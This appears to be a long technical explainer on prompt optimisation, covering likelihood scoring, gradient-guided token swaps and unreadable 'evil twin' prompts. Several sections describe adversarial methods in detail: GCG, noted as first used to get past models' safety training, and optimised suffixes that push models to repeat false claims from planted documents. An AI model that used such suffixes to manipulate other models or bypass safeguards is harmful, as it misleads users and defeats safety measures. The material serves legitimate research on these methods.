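Writing a 200-token answer takes 200 forward passes of the model, one after another. If the answer is already known, a program can feed in the prompt, the question and the whole answer together. The model then computes next-token probabilities at every position in one forward pass, and the program looks up the probability of each token in the answer. The total arithmetic is similar, but processors built for AI handle 200 positions much faster in parallel than one at a time.

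With 50 training examples, scoring the 12 rewrites in a round of PMPO takes 600 such passes, and the masking adds up to 250 more. Many of these passes can run together in a batch. Zhao and colleagues report that a full search took about 20 minutes on one Nvidia H800 processor.

This speed depends on access to the probabilities of tokens that the model did not write. vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, provides these, but commercial interfaces generally give probabilities only for generated tokens, if at all. A searcher could get around this by adding the wanted answer one token at a time, in a new request each time, but that would bring back the 200 steps and incur a charge for the whole input at each one. Zhao and colleagues advise against this workaround.

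### What PMPO's ablations show

To find out how much each of three parts of PMPO contributes, Zhao and colleagues ran an ablation, removing the parts cumulatively and testing the method on BIG-Bench Hard. They used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B as both target and optimiser.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 80.63 |
| Without masking | 79.05 |
| Also without selecting the hardest examples | 77.96 |
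| Also without the preference loss | 76.74 |

The step-by-step starting prompt scored 75.2%, so the three parts together account for most of the gain. Each part changes the score by only one or two points, and each version has only one figure, so luck in the search could explain some of these differences. The last row is the hardest to interpret because BIG-Bench Hard provides correct answers, not preference pairs.

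The table is stronger evidence for using the loss to diagnose prompts than to choose between them. Masking and hard-example selection both help the optimiser model identify what needs fixing. No version generates the same rewrites and then selects among them by accuracy, which would be needed to show whether likelihood is a good selection criterion.

### What the likelihood measures

The likelihood of a set of texts has an exact interpretation, which helps explain when it is a good guide. Suppose that someone ran a model with a hidden prompt *p*\* and kept the texts it produced, *d*₁ to *dₙ*. The task is to find a prompt *p* that makes the model behave in the same way. A standard measure of the difference between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

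KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*) = E[log *P*(*d* | *p*\*) − log *P*(*d* | *p*)],

where E means the average over texts *d* that the model produces under *p*\*. The divergence is zero if both prompts give every text the same probability, and positive otherwise.

Nobody can average over every possible text, so Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, estimate the divergence from the *n* texts available:

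(1/*n*) Σ [log *P*(*dᵢ* | *p*\*) − log *P*(*dᵢ* | *p*)].

The first term inside the brackets does not contain *p*, so it is the same for every candidate, and dropping it does not change their ranking. The remaining term, −(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*dᵢ* | *p*), is the average cross-entropy loss. The prompt that makes the texts most likely therefore also has the smallest estimated divergence from *p*\*, and a search can find it without knowing *p*\*.

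For instance, suppose two texts have log-probabilities of −10 and −12 under the hidden prompt, an average of −11. Under candidate A they have −11 and −15, an average of −13, and under candidate B they have −14 and −13, an average of −13.5. The estimated divergences are 2 for A and 2.5 for B. The candidates' averages alone are enough to rank them correctly.

In ordinary prompt optimisation there is usually no hidden prompt, because a person or a different model wrote the target answers. The algebra still works if that writer takes the place of *p*\*. Minimising the loss then brings the model's output as close as possible to what the writer would produce, in capitalisation, length and phrasing as well as correctness, even when only correctness matters.

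### Does likelihood predict accuracy?

Cho and colleagues tested whether token probabilities can identify good prompts while designing GFlowPO. They sampled 1,000 prompts across six classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. For each prompt, they computed the log-likelihood of the correct labels on the training examples, the accuracy on the same examples, and the accuracy on a separate test set. Training accuracy correlated more strongly with test accuracy than log-likelihood did on all six tasks. They describe the correlation between log-likelihood and test accuracy as weak for most of the tasks.

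The result is surprising because a finer signal than accuracy should be most useful when training examples are scarce, and each task had only 32 or 48. Accuracy on 32 examples can take only 33 values and has a standard error of about eight percentage points.

Training accuracy is itself only a moderate guide to validation accuracy. In *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024), the Spearman correlation between the two was between 0.45 and 0.55 on two tasks. A value of 1 would mean that the prompts ranked in the same order on both measures.

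Cho and colleagues' set-up probably puts likelihood at a disadvantage, because they determined the target model's answer by comparing only the probabilities of the label words. Suppose the right label is "yes" and the model gives 0.02 to "yes", 0.01 to "no" and the rest to other ways of starting a reply. The answer counts as correct, but its log-likelihood is −3.9, far worse than a coin toss between the two labels would score. Part of the gap between likelihood and accuracy may therefore come from how the model tends to start a reply, which their accuracy measure ignores.

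Sampling prompts and scoring them is also an easier test than a search, because a search keeps improving the score until it finds bad prompts that the score fails to rule out. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) gives an example. Its method uses gradients to propose new tokens, but it judges each prompt by its "energy", the negative log-likelihood of the wanted answers plus the negative log-probability of the prompt itself. The search started from prompts written by APE for 24 small language tasks, with six examples per task and Qwen2.5-7B as the target model. The table gives six of the tasks.

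| Task | Energy before | Energy after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Letter | 178 | 91 | 10 | 63 |
| Word in Context | 236 | 129 | 8 | 34 |
| Membership | 324 | 147 | 81 | 49 |
| Starting With | 191 | 141 | 33 | 14 |
| Difference | 86 | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Passivization | 110 | 66 | 100 | 100 |

Energy fell on every task in the table and fell furthest on Membership, where accuracy dropped by 32 points. Across all 24 tasks, accuracy rose on 13, fell on nine and stayed the same on two. Average accuracy rose from 60.0% to 63.2%, but more than two-thirds of that gain came from one task, Second Letter.

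The prompts suggest that the search was responding partly to the form of the model's answers. For Larger Animal, APE's prompt told the model to take two animals and return the more intelligent one. The optimised prompt refers to taking "two numbers" and finding the more significant, then says that the answer should have a certain form. This is a worse description of the task, yet accuracy rose from 51% to 66%, perhaps because the model's answers had a more suitable form. On Word in Context, the new prompt more explicitly told the model to type "same". On Membership, where the task is to pick the animals out of a list, the search added a restriction on length that probably suited the six examples but not the test set.

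Zhou and Ou attribute the failures to overfitting. Six examples would be too few for almost any score, including accuracy, so their experiment cannot show that likelihood is the worse choice. Cho and colleagues' comparison is better evidence on that point because both measures were calculated on the same examples.

*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) found a similar gap between predicting which answers are right and producing right answers. It compared eight decoding methods, which are rules for turning token probabilities into text, on six benchmarks, using open-weight models from the Qwen and Olmo families. With the method fixed, answers that a model gave higher probability were usually more likely to be right, most clearly in mathematics. On a benchmark of following exact instructions, however, models without post-training were less accurate on the answers they gave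 higher probability. Changing a method's settings to produce more probable answers lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it.

Comparing prompts is more like comparing decoding settings than comparing answers to different questions, because the questions stay the same while the set-up changes. The similarity is imperfect because Zenn and Geiping measured the probability of whatever the model wrote, while PMPO measures the probability of a known correct answer. Zenn and Geiping's result applies most directly to searches that have no correct answers and rely on the model's confidence instead.

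*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a search that adjusts the vectors representing a prompt's worked examples to raise a measure of confidence. Across 12 tasks, larger gains in confidence went with larger gains in accuracy for Llama and Gemma models, but the correlation was not statistically significant for Qwen. Optimising for longer made the model more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the prompts began to overfit to the output format.

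### Why the two measures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the logarithm. The table compares prompt A, from the worked example in the first section, with a new prompt C on the same four yes/no questions. Each entry is the probability of the right answer.

| | Prompt A | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Question 2 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Question 3 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Question 4 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
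| Mean log-likelihood | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| Right answers, taking the more probable | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Average right answers, if sampled | 2.80 | 2.96 |

Prompt C has a better log-likelihood than A but gets fewer questions right. Under C, the model is nearly certain of two answers it already got right under A, but it gives the correct answers to the other two questions probabilities just below one half. Log-likelihood rises with any increase in a correct answer's probability, even if that probability doesn't cross one half, which is the only point where accuracy changes.

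If the model samples its answers according to their probabilities, prompt C averages slightly more right answers than A, as the last row shows. C is worse here because the user always takes the more probable answer, so the right way to score a prompt depends partly on how people will run the model.

Confident mistakes cause the opposite problem. If the probability on question 4 under prompt A dropped from 0.40 to 0.001, A would still get three of the four answers right, but its mean log-likelihood would fall to −1.90, far below the −0.69 of random guessing. A single mislabelled training example can have this effect, and a search may then mainly raise the probability of the wrong label.

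Answer format matters because the likelihood is calculated for one exact string. If the wanted answer is "12" but the model would write "The answer is 12", the low probability of "12" as the first token can ruin the score. Even a multiple-choice test requires choosing which string to score. Lambert notes that one can measure the probability of the letter "A" or of the full answer next to it, and that using the letter is much simpler.

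Log-likelihood can favour a worse prompt when there are several good answers, because it scores only the wording in the training set. Suppose that under one prompt the model gives a probability of 0.2 to each of four correct translations of a sentence, so it is right 80% of the time. If the training set contains one of the four, its log-likelihood is −1.61. Another prompt might raise the probability of that translation to 0.5 and put the other half on wrong ones. The log-likelihood improves to −0.69, but accuracy falls to 50%. Longer answers make this worse, because they can vary in more places and a sum over tokens gives them more weight than short ones.

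**Reasoning** causes the most trouble for current models. When a model works through a problem before answering, the probability of its final answer depends on what it has just written. The quantity of interest is

*P*(*y* | *x*, *p*) = Σ *P*(*r* | *x*, *p*) · *P*(*y* | *x*, *r*, *p*),

summed over every possible chain of reasoning *r*, and there are far too many of these to add up. Scoring the answer straight after the question avoids the sum but measures how well the model guesses without thinking. A prompt that encourages careful work could then look no better than one that doesn't.

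For mathematics, Zhao and colleagues used the written solutions that come with the benchmarks as the target outputs. The score therefore includes reasoning, but not the model's own. The final answer is only a few tokens of a long solution, and the rest of the loss depends on how closely the model would follow the solution's steps and phrasing.

One PMPO search, on the multiple-choice algebra problems of AQUA-RAT, suggests that loss alone may not reveal when a prompt has become too narrow. The loss fell steadily from 1.974 for "Let's think step by step" to 1.796 at the 19th iteration. Meanwhile, the prompt came to describe whichever kind of problem had recently been hard. An early version mentions factors and divisibility, and the one with the lowest loss is about geometric shapes, "such as finding the curved surface area". The optimiser model had been expressly told not to narrow the task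 like this, yet the narrowed prompt still had the lowest loss. PMPO's reported accuracy on the benchmark was 84.6%, against 84.3% for the starting phrase, a difference of one correct answer in 254.

### Where the signal works, and how to repair it

Likelihood is most useful when the answer is short, has one accepted form and comes straight after the question, as in sorting messages into categories or answering multiple-choice questions. It also suits models that haven't been trained to answer people. Lambert observes that evaluators use log-likelihood more often for these models because they lack the question-and-answer format needed to mark their written answers. Such models are also poor at criticising prompts, so textual feedback is a weak alternative.

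The loss also works well when the wanted text is itself the goal, as when someone wants a model to write in a house style and so cares about phrasing and length. Fine-tuning is a related case because it adjusts the model's weights to lower the same loss. In *Training Prompt Matters* (2026), prompts with a lower loss before fine-tuning led to better performance afterwards on tasks outside the training set. Those prompts were used during training, so the finding does not show that a low loss indicates a good prompt for a model whose weights stay fixed.

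The quality of the current prompt may also matter. In Zhou and Ou's experiment, the nine tasks that started below 50% accuracy gained 6.6 points on average, and the other 15 gained 1.1. This fits APE's original idea that likelihood helps most among poor prompts. However, two large gains account for the difference, and low scores have more room to rise.

For tasks with fixed labels, the simplest fix is to rescale the label probabilities so that they add up to 1. The 0.02 for "yes" and 0.01 for "no" in the earlier example become 0.67 and 0.33, and how the model tends to start a reply no longer affects the score. Rescaling doesn't help with prompt C, whose label probabilities already add up to 1. For that problem, a search can rank prompts by accuracy first and use likelihood only to break ties. This would put A ahead of C, and also ahead of prompt B from the first section, which had the same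 accuracy as A but less certainty.

When several wordings are acceptable, it helps to compare the probabilities of a good answer and a bad one in a similar style. A prompt that merely favours the style raises the probability of both, so the comparison removes some of the irrelevant differences. The preference loss does this if the pairs differ mainly in quality. If the preferred responses are also longer or more formal, the search can improve its score by finding prompts that favour length or formality instead.

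For reasoning tasks, the search can let the model reason first and then score the probability it gives the right answer, as Das and colleagues do. This loses most of the speed advantage, because the model has to generate text again. Each attempt still gets a graded score, which can distinguish an attempt that was close to the right answer from one that was far off.

More examples help with all of these methods. Zhao and colleagues warn that PMPO tends to overfit when it has only one training example, and Zhou and Ou's results show that six can be too few. A search can also use likelihood first and accuracy later. Scoring by likelihood takes so little compute that a search can screen hundreds of rewrites this way. The target model can then write full answers under the best ten or so, on examples the search has not used, and the final choice is based on the accuracy of those answers. A good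 prompt with an unusual answer format could fail the screening, so it is safer to let a few candidates through at random.

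## How do gradients choose the words of a prompt?

An optimiser can use token probabilities to rank prompts, but it can also use gradients to estimate which words to change. Ordinary gradient descent would move each token's embedding a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Gradient steps can't directly update a hard prompt because tokens are discrete. Suppose the embedding of "film" is (1, 0) and a gradient step moves it to (0.95, 0.10). No word has that embedding, and the nearest one is probably still "film". A search can instead use the gradient to predict the effect of replacing the current token with a different one, or it can let the embedding move freely and then convert it back into a token.

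### Predicting the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used predicted swaps to find small changes that fool text classifiers. Over a short distance the loss changes almost in a straight line, so the slope multiplied by the distance gives the approximate change. Let *e*_a be the embedding of the current token, *e*_b the embedding of a possible replacement, and *g* the gradient of the loss at *e*_a. Then

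*L*(*e*_b) − *L*(*e*_a) ≈ *g* · (*e*_b − *e*_a),

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Mathematicians call this a first-order estimate. It ignores the curvature of the loss, which matters more as the distance grows.

For example, let *g* = (0.5, −1.0) and *e*_a = (1, 0). The table gives the predicted change in loss for three replacements. The last column gives the actual change for one possible loss function, discussed below.

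| Replacement *e*_b | *e*_b − *e*_a | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 − 1.0 = −1.5 | +0.5 |
| (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

One backward pass gives a separate *g* for every position in the prompt. Multiplying each *g* by every embedding in the vocabulary then gives an estimate for every possible swap. Ranking the replacements at one position requires only *g* · *e*_b, because *g* · *e*_a is the same for all of them.

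HotFlip mostly replaced single characters, looking for swaps that raised the classifier's loss. An exact search would have needed to run the classifier once for every possible change. In one news story, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. By combining several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when they required 90% confidence in the wrong label.

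### Why the search still has to run the model

The predictions in the table rank (0, 1) first, but this replacement can easily increase the loss. Suppose the true loss for an embedding (*x*, *y*) is 0.5*x* − *y* + 2*y*². Its gradient at (1, 0) is exactly (0.5, −1.0), which gives the predictions in the table. But as *y* increases from 0, the loss falls only until *y* reaches 0.25, then climbs past its starting value. Moving to (0, 1) raises the loss by 0.5, and the replacement ranked second is the one that lowers it.

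The gradient contains no information about that curve, so the only way to find out a new token's effect is to insert it and run the model forwards. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) built this check into a search for prompts. It added a few "trigger" tokens to every input and improved them one at a time. For each position, it used the gradient on a batch of examples to shortlist 10 to 100 replacements. It then computed the likelihood of the right labels with each replacement on a separate batch and kept the best.

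The target models, BERT and RoBERTa, were early language models that fill in a missing word. BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative with 63.2% accuracy using a hand-written prompt and 82.3% using a prompt found by the search. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 85.2% to 91.4%. RoBERTa's best prompt put "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the missing word.

Some of this gain may have come from the choice of answer words rather than the prompt. With the hand-written prompt, the model had to choose between "fantastic" and "terrible", while AutoPrompt also selected the words that would count as positive or negative. On fact recall, where the answers were fixed names, AutoPrompt's first guess was right 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single-prompt method.

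### Greedy coordinate search

Greedy coordinate search, or GCG, extends this idea to all positions at once. It dates from 2023, when researchers first used it to find text that gets past models' safety training. Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, used it to make models answer from a document even when they disagreed with it. They added a suffix of 20 tokens to the end of the document and optimised only those tokens:

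1. Start with the letter "x" repeated 20 times.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards to get the gradient at all 20 positions.
3. At each position, shortlist the 256 replacements with the lowest predicted loss.
4. Create 512 candidate suffixes, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the shortlists.
5. Run the model forwards on every candidate to compute its actual loss.
6. Adopt the candidate with the lowest loss and return to step 2. Stop after 100 steps.

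The search is "greedy" because it takes the best available change, even if a worse one now would lead to a better suffix later. Changing one token at a time also keeps the estimates usable, because swaps made together can alter each other's effects.

Over the whole search, the model evaluates 100 × 512 = 51,200 candidates. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, testing every possible single swap would take 2 million forward passes at each step. The shortlists contain only 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and each step tests at most a tenth of them.

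The gradient is a coarse filter. It eliminates more than 99.7% of the swaps without a test, but within a shortlist the top replacement is no more likely to be tested than the one ranked 256th. Each evaluation takes only one forward pass, but producing a suffix for one document and one question takes 51,200 evaluations.

### How accurate is the estimate?

The linear estimate can be quite accurate for small changes. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested it on eight worked solutions to maths problems, using Qwen2.5-1.5B. It shrank the vector for one token at one layer and measured the drop in the log-likelihood of the answer. Among the changes with the largest effects, the median drop was within about 10% of the prediction. But swapping a token replaces the whole vector, including its direction, which shrinking doesn't change.

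The effect of even a modest change in wording can grow as the prompt passes through the model. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) compared the internal vectors that models compute for prompts with the same meaning. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between these vectors rose from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. An image classifier they also studied mostly brought similar inputs closer together. Liu and Chu use the linear estimate to explain why rewording a prompt affects the model's answers. They acknowledge that the estimate may introduce errors, but they don't measure how large these are.

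Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, argue that AutoPrompt and GCG have to test many candidates because the gradient estimate is less reliable for tokens far from the current one in embedding space. They were searching for glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that a model cannot repeat correctly. Their search considers only the 32 tokens closest to the current one, where the estimate should be most reliable, and computes exact scores for the best eight. It found about 10% more glitch tokens than earlier detectors, but those relied on patterns in the embeddings, so the comparison doesn't show how much the restriction improved the estimate. In a prompt search, the same restriction could rule out the large changes in wording that help most.

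The most direct measurement of how well gradients rank word swaps comes from *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), which searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, to find out what the feature represents. On this task, swaps that improved the prompt were spread almost evenly through the gradient's ranking, although the largest improvements tended to rank nearer the top. The paper's method uses the gradient for only half of its steps. In the rest, it draws replacements from the model's predictions of what text would come next.

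The estimate may work better for ordinary prompts, because a small change nearly always alters the likelihood of an answer a little. The features that Cardoso and colleagues studied are inactive on most inputs, so a small change often has no effect on them.

### A suffix that makes a model follow a document

Ho and colleagues' experiment shows that GCG can work well despite these errors. They gave models passages containing a false claim, such as that the BBC develops macOS, and then asked about it. They kept only the cases in which the model rejected the claim, so the success rate without a suffix was zero. A suffix succeeded if the model gave the passage's answer, or attributed it to the passage, without taking it back. Claude Opus 5 judged the answers and agreed closely with one of the researchers on the sample they both labelled.

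Some passages were written to assert the false claim throughout. Others were real web text in which only the first mention of a name had been changed, so the rest of the text often contradicted the claim. The target models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives success rates in percent.

| | Written: Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Web: Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
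| 20 random tokens | 29.0 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 12.5 | 17.9 | 14.0 |
| Best instruction | 96.0 | 68.9 | 99.4 | 73.7 | 39.3 | 54.3 |
| Optimised suffix | 100.0 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 88.2 | 92.9 | 95.3 |

The instructions were plain requests, for example to answer strictly according to the context even if it is false. Ho and colleagues reported whichever instruction scored best on the test, which favours the instructions. But the suffix had a bigger advantage, because the search fitted a new suffix to each passage and question, with the passage's answer as its target.

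A fairer comparison uses one suffix for every passage. Ho and colleagues optimised a suffix for each model on 20 passages, with 256 candidates at each of 500 steps. That is 128,000 candidates, or 2.56 million tests if each candidate runs on all 20 passages. On new passages of the written kind, the suffix succeeded 96.9% of the time on Llama, 85.9% on Mistral and 90.8% on Gemma. The best instruction, a sentence anyone could write, scored 98.5%, 67.1% and 100%. The suffix therefore beat the instruction only on Mistral, the model that responded worst to instructions.

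Further tests mostly rule out the possibility that the individual suffixes worked by encoding the answer. When Ho and colleagues blanked out the answer in the passage and kept the suffix, the models gave that answer only 12% to 15% of the time. When they replaced the answer with a different name, Llama gave the new name in 90.3% of cases, Mistral in 73.6% and Gemma in 59.4%. Without the suffix, these rates were all below 8%.

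The effect often didn't extend beyond the question in the loss. A model that answers that the BBC develops macOS should also answer that the developer is based in the United Kingdom. With a suffix optimised only for the original question, Llama answered 16.3% of such follow-up questions in line with the passage. Including some follow-up questions in the loss raised its score on others to 68.4%. Llama also kept to the passage's answer only 17.4% of the time when asked the original question again, and in one case it added that its first statement had been incorrect.

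The wording of the target mattered too. The standard target was the passage's answer followed by a full stop and a marker that ends the reply. When Ho and colleagues replaced the full stop and marker with "because", success on 60 cases fell from 100% to 75%. The model would give the passage's answer, then abandon it while explaining it.

A low loss did not guarantee success even with the standard target. One passage claimed that the novelist Zora Neale Hurston was the main character of her book *Their Eyes Were Watching God*. The search reached a loss of 0.008, or a probability of about 99% per target token, yet Llama correctly named Janie Crawford. Ho and colleagues explain that the target covers only the start of a reply, so the model can still change its answer afterwards. This fits the seven web-text failures in which Llama gave the passage's answer and then withdrew it, but not this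 reply, which never began with the target. One possible cause is that the suffix, once written out as text, split into different tokens from those the search had optimised.

### Moving the vectors and rounding them

A search can also train a soft prompt instead of predicting swaps, then replace each vector with the nearest real token. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) reports that this rounding makes an effective soft prompt much worse. Training lowers the loss for one set of vectors, but rounding replaces them with a set whose loss the search never measured.

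Rounding after every step solves that problem but can leave the search stuck. Suppose two tokens sit at 0 and 1 on a line, and the gradient moves the prompt 0.2 towards 1 at each step. Starting from 0, the search moves to 0.2, rounds back to 0, and repeats this indefinitely. A larger step would fix this example but could overshoot good tokens elsewhere.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid getting stuck by keeping the unrounded vectors as well. Their method, PEZ, repeats three operations:

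1. Round the continuous vectors *P* to the nearest tokens, giving *P*′.
2. Compute the gradient *g* of the loss at *P*′, where the prompt consists of real tokens.
3. Apply it to the unrounded vectors: *P* ← *P* − *γg*, where *γ* sets the size of the step.

In the example, *P* now moves from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.6 the nearest token is 1, so the prompt changes. The small updates add up, whereas rounding after each one would have erased them. PEZ needs one forward and one backward pass per step, with no candidates to test, but it never checks whether a new token has improved the prompt.

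*Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations* (Wang, Wang and Shang, 2025) combines this kind of memory with GCG's checks in a method called SGCG. For each position in the prompt, SGCG keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary. At each step it picks a position, adjusts the scores using the gradient, adds random noise, and takes the token with the highest total, so it never has to round a vector to a real token. It then runs the model and keeps the change only if the loss is the lowest among its recent attempts. The scores retain information from earlier changes, whereas GCG starts afresh with a new gradient at every step.

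Wang and colleagues tested this on six text-classification datasets with 16 training examples per class. The table gives the average accuracy across the datasets, in percent.

| Method | GPT-2 Large | OPT-350M |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding after every step | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| GCG | 80.7 | 79.5 |
| SGCG | 81.8 | 79.4 |

SGCG did slightly better than GCG on one model and about the same on the other, so using past gradients added little. Rejecting changes that raised the loss mattered more. When Wang and colleagues let SGCG accept such changes, accuracy on OPT-350M fell from 88.0% to 75.3% on one set of film reviews and from 84.0% to 68.1% on product reviews. It rose by 2.5 points on another set of film reviews, where they think the version that rejected those changes had overfitted.

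*LatentPrompt* (Bystroński, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) also avoids rounding, but without gradients. It blends the embeddings of two whole prompts and has a language model write out the result as text.

Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) found in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* that PEZ did better than GCG at finding prompts that reproduce an image. They took images that a model had generated from 100 known prompts and tried to recover a prompt for each image. The searches maximised a score for how well the text matched the image. GCG came close to its best prompt within about 25 steps, then hardly improved. PEZ improved more slowly, but it took much less time and its final prompts produced images closer to the originals. GCG's score was slightly higher, but the score was a poor predictor of how similar the images would be.

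Williams and colleagues also ran a random search that tested as many candidates per step as GCG but chose them without a gradient. It performed about as well as GCG, and they ask why the gradient made so little difference. One possible reason, based on Cardoso and colleagues' measurements, is that helpful swaps are almost as common outside the gradient's shortlist as inside it, so a random sample of 512 will usually contain one too.

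## Can gradient search produce instructions that people can read?

AutoPrompt's best prompt for film reviews, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", is typical of what gradient searches find. Nobody can tell what task such a prompt describes or check it for mistakes. A loss that depends only on the model's output doesn't penalise unreadable prompts. Almost none of the possible strings are sentences, so even if only a tiny fraction of the nonsense strings lower the loss, a search that swaps one token at a time will usually reach one of them before a readable prompt.

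### Nonsense that works like an ordinary prompt

Melamed and colleagues tested how closely a nonsense string can reproduce the effect of a normal prompt. They had Vicuna 7B, an open-weight chat model, write 100 answers to each of 100 ordinary instructions. For each instruction, they then used GCG to search for a prompt that made those answers as likely as possible. They call the results "evil twins" because the strings have much the same effect as the original instructions but people can't understand them.

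Closeness is measured by the KL divergence described earlier, so a lower number means a closer match. For comparison, GPT-4 generated prompts from the answers that could have produced them. The table shows one case.

| Prompt | Source | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe the star formation process." | Original | 0 |
| "What leads to the creation of new stars?" | GPT-4's suggestion | 16.3 |
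| "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect" | Gradient search | 4.4 |

A divergence of 4.4 means a typical answer is about 80 times more probable under the original prompt than under the nonsense string. The ratio for GPT-4's suggestion is about 12 million. Both ratios are for whole answers, so the difference at any one word is far smaller.

The search's results depended heavily on its starting point. It came closer to the original prompt than GPT-4's suggestion did on only 54% of the prompts when it began from arbitrary tokens, but on 92% when it began from that suggestion. Starting from GPT-4's suggestion, it often turned a clear sentence into a partly garbled one. For one set of answers, GPT-4 suggested "Describe strategies for making a city more eco-friendly", which had a divergence of 12.1. The search reduced this to 3.6 with a string that includes "making a city more eco Ley í Hä czy".

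These results show that people can't judge from the wording alone how a prompt will make a model behave. A sensible paraphrase can differ more from the original in its effects than a string of fragments does. The best prompt can still be readable, though. The original instruction is readable and has a divergence of zero, so in each case a better readable prompt existed and the search failed to find it. The comparison also favours the nonsense prompts, because GPT-4's suggestions weren't improved by further search. A prompt with a high divergence may also still get a good answer about stars, in different words.

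### How much of the nonsense matters?

The strings contain some recognisable words, such as "stars", but the odd-looking tokens also affect the model's behaviour. Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing single tokens with a placeholder, which usually changed the behaviour more for the evil twins than for the original prompts.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) reported more mixed results in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They studied 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B, an open-weight model, each of which produced exactly the same continuation as a passage of ordinary text. About 20% of the tokens could be removed without changing the continuation. They then tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, and these substitutes tended to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for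 "Ireland". Other tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes, so they seem to fill a position without adding any particular meaning. The last token was almost impossible to replace, and it usually led naturally into the text that followed.

One of these prompts begins "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark. The model continues with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The word "critics" and the quotation mark largely explain this continuation, and the search could have left out "proper", "SP" and "184".

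The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Melamed and colleagues measured any shift in the model's probabilities, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues counted only changes in the generated text, and a token can shift the probabilities without changing the text.

The four researchers on the second study also marked the tokens that looked important to them. The marked tokens had a median of two substitutes, compared with 15 for the unmarked ones, so the researchers' judgements were informative. However, they could see the continuation while marking. Someone reviewing a prompt before use would have to predict its output, which is much harder than explaining the prompt after seeing the output.

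Optimised prompts can be unreadable even when every token is a whole word. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) trained a small model on children's stories with a vocabulary of whole words. For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", the search found a twin that starts "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends "pinched waved glanced dancers." Removing the twin's final full stop changed the model's behaviour about six times as much as removing any other token. The full stop was also the most influential token in the original sentence, but "Tom" came second there, with about half the influence. The twin also contains "Tom", but it is not among the twin's three most influential tokens.

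### Adding a penalty for improbable text

An obvious remedy is the fluency penalty mentioned in the first section, which can be written as

*L*_total = *L*_task + *λ* · (−log *P*(*p*)),

where *λ* sets how much fluency counts. Some methods use perplexity for the second term, which has a similar effect.

*Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* introduced FluentPrompt in 2022 to search for readable prompts. At each step, the method moves the prompt's vectors along the gradient of the combined loss, adds random noise, and rounds each vector to the nearest token. The noise, which shrinks over time, helps the search find varied prompts instead of repeatedly settling on similar ones. The target model was GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). The table shows results for classifying film reviews.

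| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | – |
| Gibberish containing "disgusting" and "Rated jer" (no penalty) | 87.6 | Over 1,000,000 |
| "Kubrick, "The Shining" | 87.5 | 13.1 |
| "disappointing." followed by two line breaks and a quotation mark | 84.4 | 4.1 |

The penalty made the prompts far more fluent with little or no loss of accuracy, but it did not turn them into instructions. The Kubrick prompt doesn't tell anyone to classify a review. According to the paper, good prompts work partly because they match the subject of the task and partly because they correct a bias in the model. Given a neutral text such as "This is a movie review", GPT-2 favours one label over the other. A word like "disappointing" may offset a tendency to answer "positive". On neutral text, the effective prompts balanced the two labels more evenly than human-written prompts did. Someone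 reading one of these prompts would be unlikely to guess that it works by correcting a bias.

A prompt can also have low perplexity and still be unreadable. On a news-sorting task, the prompt with the lowest perplexity, 2.4, was a fragment of a web address ending in "Superhero". Such fragments are very predictable to a model trained on web pages.

The average results for longer prompts are less impressive than the examples. With ten tokens, the penalty improved accuracy on all three tasks, with the largest gain on product reviews, from 75.3% to 86.4%. But the average log perplexity only fell to about 10, which corresponds to perplexities of roughly 19,000 to 34,000, so these prompts are still far from ordinary English.

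Melamed and colleagues had less success when they added a fluency penalty to their search for evil twins. The penalised search came closer to the original prompt than the unpenalised one in only 30% of cases. Its prompts contained fewer strange tokens but were still hard to read. One ends "when atomic weapons född used". They also removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens because they did not occur in an English corpus. This got rid of the foreign characters and had no significant effect on closeness, but the search could still produce strings like "great values some proved For family Family importance".

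### Why a penalty may not be enough

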